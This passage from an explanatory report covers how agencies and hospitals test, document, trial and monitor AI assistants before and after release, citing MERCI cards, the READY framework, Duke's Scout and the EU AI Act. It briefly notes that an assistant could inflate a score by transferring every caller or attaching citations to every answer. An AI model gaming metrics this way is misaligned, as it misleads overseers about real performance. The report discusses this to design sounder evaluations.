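The strict gate released fewer bad versions than the simple rule but held back more harmless ones. Testing on more cases reduced both kinds of error. With 200 cases, the simple rule released fewer bad versions and far more harmless ones than the strict gate did with 20. Even with 200 cases, the strict gate released more than a fifth of the versions that were 5 points worse, so neither rule would be safe enough for urgent calls.

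For trials that must succeed on two outcomes, FDA also recommends making up for the greater chance of failure with a larger trial, and rejects relaxing the standard for each outcome. Besides testing more cases or setting fewer floors, an agency can limit the release to calls the assistant handles well. P, for example, might answer general questions if something else picks out the urgent callers first.

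The last objection is that a measure loses its meaning once people aim for it. In Maiorano's companion study, evidence coverage depended on whether an answer showed a citation, so a team could raise the score by attaching a citation to every answer. Similarly, in the P and Q packet, an assistant that transferred every caller to a person would score 1.00 on urgent routing but overwhelm the staff. The agency therefore needs a maximum for over-triage as well as a minimum for urgent routing, just as a test of abstention needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

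New held-out cases also make it harder to tune an assistant to the test. Madad also withheld the exact phrases that trigger a failure for encouraging dependence, although vetted researchers can request them. This makes the rule harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check for fairness. An agency could publish its definitions and keep only the test cases private.

### Comparison with existing practice

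If the agency rejects an assistant for falling below a floor, people keep using the existing service, so the agency should run the same cases through that service too. Suppose the existing phone menu sends 70% of urgent callers to a person. Of 20,000 urgent calls a year, 6,000 don't get through at once. P would reduce that to 4,000 and Q to 600. If Q were not available, rejecting P outright would leave urgent callers worse off, and the agency might do better to release P for a limited period while it repairs the routing.

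If, instead, trained staff now answer every call and recognise 99% of urgent ones, the service misses only 200 urgent callers, and Q would miss 400 more. The agency would then have to either show that Q brings callers a benefit that outweighs this, such as much shorter waits, or keep staff on the first part of every call. The comparison should include people who hang up before anyone answers, because a test based only on completed calls would make the existing service look better than it is.

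Sometimes the best alternative is much simpler software. Maiorano compared two sets of instructions for GPT-4.1 on the ticket-sorting task. Their average routing accuracy was 29.5% and 29.2% on customer-support tickets, and 39.3% and 40.8% on IT tickets. A conventional text classifier, which works from word frequencies, scored 50.0% on the customer-support tickets and 88.0% on the IT tickets. GPT-4.1 had no examples to learn from, and newer models may do better, but an agency that compared only the two sets of instructions would have missed the most accurate option.

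## Recording the packet and renewing it when the system changes

A release decision applies to the version the team tested. Months later, someone at the agency will need to know what that version was and why it passed, often because part of the system has changed.

In October 2026 Komarla and Szymanski published a real example of such a record, which they call a MERCI card, from Redo.io, a nonprofit that Komarla founded. The team writes a new card after every round of testing, even if it releases nothing. The California Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparity in how similar cases ended. Redo.io's ordinary software computes the statistics, and a language model drafts a report on what they show, where they conflict and what the data can't support. An attorney must review each report before filing it.

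### A legal-evidence card, entry by entry

The card covers the second round of testing.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 30 reports, and 18 for choosing the model |
| Scoring | Nine dimensions, each from 0 to 1 |
| Weights | Comparison of statistical methods counts five times as much as any other dimension, because it scored lowest in the first round |
| Model | Opus, chosen from 11 configurations |
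| Model judge | GPT, 15 runs per report |
| Human review | Three experts, with an alpha of 0.08 |
| Scores | Judge's average 0.92, experts' average 0.88 |
| Weakest dimensions | Comparison of methods (0.74) and limitations of the data (0.75), both from the judge |
| Floors | Not set in advance |
| Known problems | No variation in the judge's scores on four dimensions; experts' scores unreliable |
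| Decision | Iterate |

A floor of 0.80 on every dimension would have blocked release because two dimensions scored below it, even though the average of 0.92 looked high enough. The team had set no floors before seeing the scores, which Komarla and Szymanski treat as a finding in itself.

With extra weight on comparing methods, the judge's score for that dimension rose only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.74, and the experts' score fell by 0.02. The rise is hard to attribute to the extra weight because the team had also changed the model's instructions and background material.

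An alpha of 0.08 means the experts agreed barely more than they would have by chance. The team blamed an ambiguous rubric and decided to calibrate the experts before the next round. But the experts might actually disagree about what makes a good comparison. The card includes both the figure and the team's interpretation, so a reader can accept the figure while doubting the interpretation.

The card lists the four dimensions whose scores did not vary as possible ceilings, where every report gets full marks. But the detailed scores suggest that one of them is limitations, which the judge scored at 0.75. In the first round, before the team expanded the material on data limitations, the judge gave the same average and the experts gave 0.96. The judge may have been repeating a fixed response, in which case the low score reflects a fault in the judge, not in the reports.

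The published figures also let a reader find mistakes in the record. According to the card, the judge scored the use of sample sizes 0.20 lower than the experts did, but the judge's score was 1.00 and the experts' was 0.80, so the judge was more lenient. The paper is also inconsistent about which model graded the three GPT configurations when the team was choosing a model. According to the text, GPT graded them, which risks favouritism. According to the table, Opus did, so different judges scored different candidates. Either way, the comparison between model families is less reliable than it looks.

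### What the record has to hold

The MERCI specification separates choices, which need a reason, from computed results and plain facts such as dates. A benefits assistant's packet could contain six kinds of entry, based on this specification and READY, the framework from Chatrath and colleagues.

- Versions of everything that affects the result: the model, instructions, documents, tools, routing rules, test cases and graders. READY also stores software build identifiers and random seeds. "Opus" and "GPT", the names on the published MERCI card, would not identify the models a year later.
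- Choices and their reasons, such as why the floor for urgent routing is 95%.
- Measurements, stored apart from assumptions. READY keeps each case's result in one record and attaches the assumed success of human review to the final profile, so another organisation can apply its own assumption to the same results.
- Known gaps, such as the lack of calls in Spanish.
- The decision, its conditions, and the name of the person who made it.
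- Failed attempts. A configuration that the team abandoned in the second round is worth knowing about when someone proposes a similar one in the fifth.

A team may also run out of money or conclude that more changes won't help. Komarla and Szymanski consider it legitimate to stop without a release. The last card then records which dimensions failed and why, so that the team can try again when a better model appears.

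They also acknowledge three limits of their card. It contains mathematical notation, so the attorneys and advocates whom Redo.io serves can't easily use it to judge whether the system is ready. It shows what happened in each round but not why. And it reflects the developers' priorities at the time, which may change.

The first limit matters most for a release decision, because the person responsible for it may not be a developer. They suggest adding a plain summary. For the benefits line, it might read: "Version 3 may explain reporting rules to callers in English. Staff must take every crisis call. We have not tested it on appeals."

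### Recompute, regrade or rerun

The packet goes out of date if no tests are repeated after the system changes, but repeating all of them every time would be expensive. READY therefore has a rule for each of three kinds of change.

| What changed | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Only an assumption | Reviewers turn out to be less accurate than assumed | Recompute the result from the saved measurements |
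| The scoring | An answer about appeals must now mention that payments stop | Regrade the saved answers, if the logs hold everything the new scoring needs |
| The system or the population | A new model, a new search tool, or the first calls from another state | Run the assistant again and repeat the qualification |

Suppose the assistant handles 70% of cases alone, and the agency estimates reliability at 0.87, assuming that reviewers get 80% of the other cases right. If a planted-error test then shows that reviewers get only 70% right, the estimate falls to 0.84. With a target of 0.85, the assistant no longer qualifies, and the agency can determine this without running the assistant. The agency could send more cases to review, but it would need new held-out cases to test the new threshold.

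Regrading depends on what the team saved. If the logs contain full answers, a grader can look for the sentence about payments. If the new scoring depends on whether the assistant opened the current appeals rule and the logs don't record searches, the team has to run those cases again. Either way, the team creates a new record and keeps the old one, because people used the old result to make the original decision.

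Chatrath and colleagues propose rerunning the agent after any material change to it, but they don't define "material" in detail. A team might be tempted to treat a few extra lines of instructions as too small to count.

### When better instructions make an assistant worse

In a January 2026 study, Commey tested such changes on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. One change added general rules to the user's prompt, and another added a full set of improved system instructions. The table shows how many of the 30 cases per task passed every check.

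| Task | Qwen, original | Qwen, rules added | Qwen, full instructions | Llama, original | Llama, rules added | Llama, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a fixed format | 4 | 22 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Answering from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| All 90 cases | 50 | 48 | 65 | 39 | 44 | 68 |

The added rules barely changed Qwen's total, but they raised extraction by 18 cases and lowered document-based answers by 17. The full instructions raised the total from 50 to 65, so a team that tracked only the total would have released that version as an improvement, even though Qwen lost 10 of its 26 good answers from documents.

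The added rules also slightly improved Llama's answers from documents, so the results of testing new instructions on one model may not hold for another. Commey also tried a gentler version of the rules, which told the models to respect each task's format and sources. Performance on document-based answers still fell, from 26 to 21 for Qwen and from 19 to 16 for Llama.

Qwen's fall is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences could be. Commey wrote the tasks, the instructions and the checks, and ran each case once. The checks on document-based answers looked only for citation marks and expected words. Many of the original extraction failures were formatting errors, such as extra text around the data, so the gains in extraction partly reflect a weak starting point. Although the study doesn't show how often larger models react this way, it does show that a team should rerun all its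 measures after changing the instructions, including those it did not mean to affect.

### Trial use before full release

Test cases can't reproduce every condition of live service, such as slow record systems or callers who talk over the assistant. Many hospitals therefore run a silent trial first. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as running a frozen system on live clinical data without showing clinicians its output. The paper cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

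On a benefits line, staff would answer every call as usual while the assistant logged the path and answer it would have chosen. Graders would then examine the differences, since staff can be wrong too. The method works well for routing from a caller's first words but less well for conversations, because callers respond to the questions staff ask rather than the ones the assistant would have asked. It also can't measure how well reviewers catch the assistant's errors, because they never see its drafts.

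The results of a silent trial can go directly into the packet. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a silent run of an imaging system, which was not a language model, helped the hospital choose the system's settings and prepare a formal safety case. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a lack of clear guidance on how to run silent trials and large differences in what they measure. A packet that mentions a silent trial should therefore give its length, the number of cases, and who graded the output.

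The next step is to let a few people use the assistant. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set beforehand. For example, an agency might stop the rollout if the assistant gives a single wrong appeal deadline. If 1% of calls had such an error, a rollout of 300 calls would very likely include one, but the agency would find it only if someone checked every call.

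Teams usually want to improve the assistant during this stage, but doing so mixes tuning with measurement. Penda, a company that runs primary care clinics in Kenya, therefore adjusted its tool, AI Consult, during an induction period before the main evaluation, which ran from March 1 to April 18, 2025. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received and compare similar visits with and without visible advice.

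### What Duke found between trial and launch

Duke University Health System released Scout, an assistant that searches a patient's record and cites its sources, over about ten months. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from September to December 2025, an overlapping limited launch, and access for 8,306 accounts from July 9, 2026. In the trial, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, and its accuracy met the preset standard. Reviewers found no invented content in 187 claims. If the claims were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

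Duke found two serious defects after the trial. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. It added this rule to the task, and later to the instructions for all of Scout.

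In May, testers found that part of the search could fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, so it could then have written an unsupported answer. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests that run before each new version is deployed.

These defects are a good reason to release in stages, since the trial results alone would have justified a wider launch. But the repairs also changed the system. Under READY's rule, a new system-wide instruction calls for a rerun, and Commey's results show why. Yeh and colleagues did not re-evaluate task performance in their deployment study, so the trial's figures are for an earlier version of Scout than the one most users received.

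Duke also lets clinicians save their own prompts for reuse, and asks for more evidence as more people use each one. A prompt for one person needs no further evidence, but that person must check every output. For a trial with up to about five users, the prompt must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases. For 6 to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and add safety to the criteria. Wider use needs approval from the health system and continuing automatic checks.

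Linking the evidence to the number of users is sensible, but the early thresholds are low. With five cases, a prompt must pass all five to beat 85%, and its true success rate could still be only 55%. Yeh and colleagues say nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, clinicians had saved and used 752 prompts, and two had completed approval for the whole system.

### Signals that reopen the decision

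After release, the team can run many of its automatic checks on live traffic. Commey recommends investigating when the live results drift from the original test results. The table lists some signals for a benefits line.

| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The share of calls passed to staff rises or falls | Callers have changed, or routing has | Grade a random sample of calls |
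| Reviewers correct far fewer drafts | The drafts are better, or reviewers have stopped reading | Repeat the planted-error test |
| Callers ask about a benefit that the packet doesn't cover | The population has changed | Send those calls to staff and test new cases |
| The supplier updates the model | The system has changed | Rerun the packet |
| Staff confirm a severe error | Unknown | Suspend that kind of answer and search the logs for others |

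The team should decide in advance how large a change should trigger an alarm. Suppose the assistant passed 10% of calls to staff in testing, and the line receives 1,000 calls a week. By chance, the weekly share would fall outside 8.1% to 11.9% about one week in 20, which means two or three false alarms a year from this signal alone. A band from 7.2% to 12.8% would produce a false alarm about once in seven years, but the team would take longer to detect a small real change.

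Suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version, so it is worth rerunning a fixed set of cases every month. Complaints are a poor measure of errors because most callers can't tell that a plausible deadline is wrong, so regular grading of random calls is more reliable.

When the team finds an error, it has to identify the people affected. Duke logs each use of a saved prompt with the response, citations and any feedback, so it can trace who used a faulty prompt. It also built an error form into Scout because informal reports took too long to sort as use grew. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their systems.

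### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so it would cover an assistant that assesses claims but might not cover one that only explains reporting rules.

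Once the duties apply, Article 11 of the Act will require the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes into service and to keep it up to date. The documentation includes the test data, the metrics, and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs they control for at least six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the July 2026 amendment simplified the documentation duties for smaller firms.

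The record of changes can determine whether the law applies. The Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that replaces its assistant's model in 2028 may therefore bring an older system under the Act two years early, and it will need the earlier records to show what changed.
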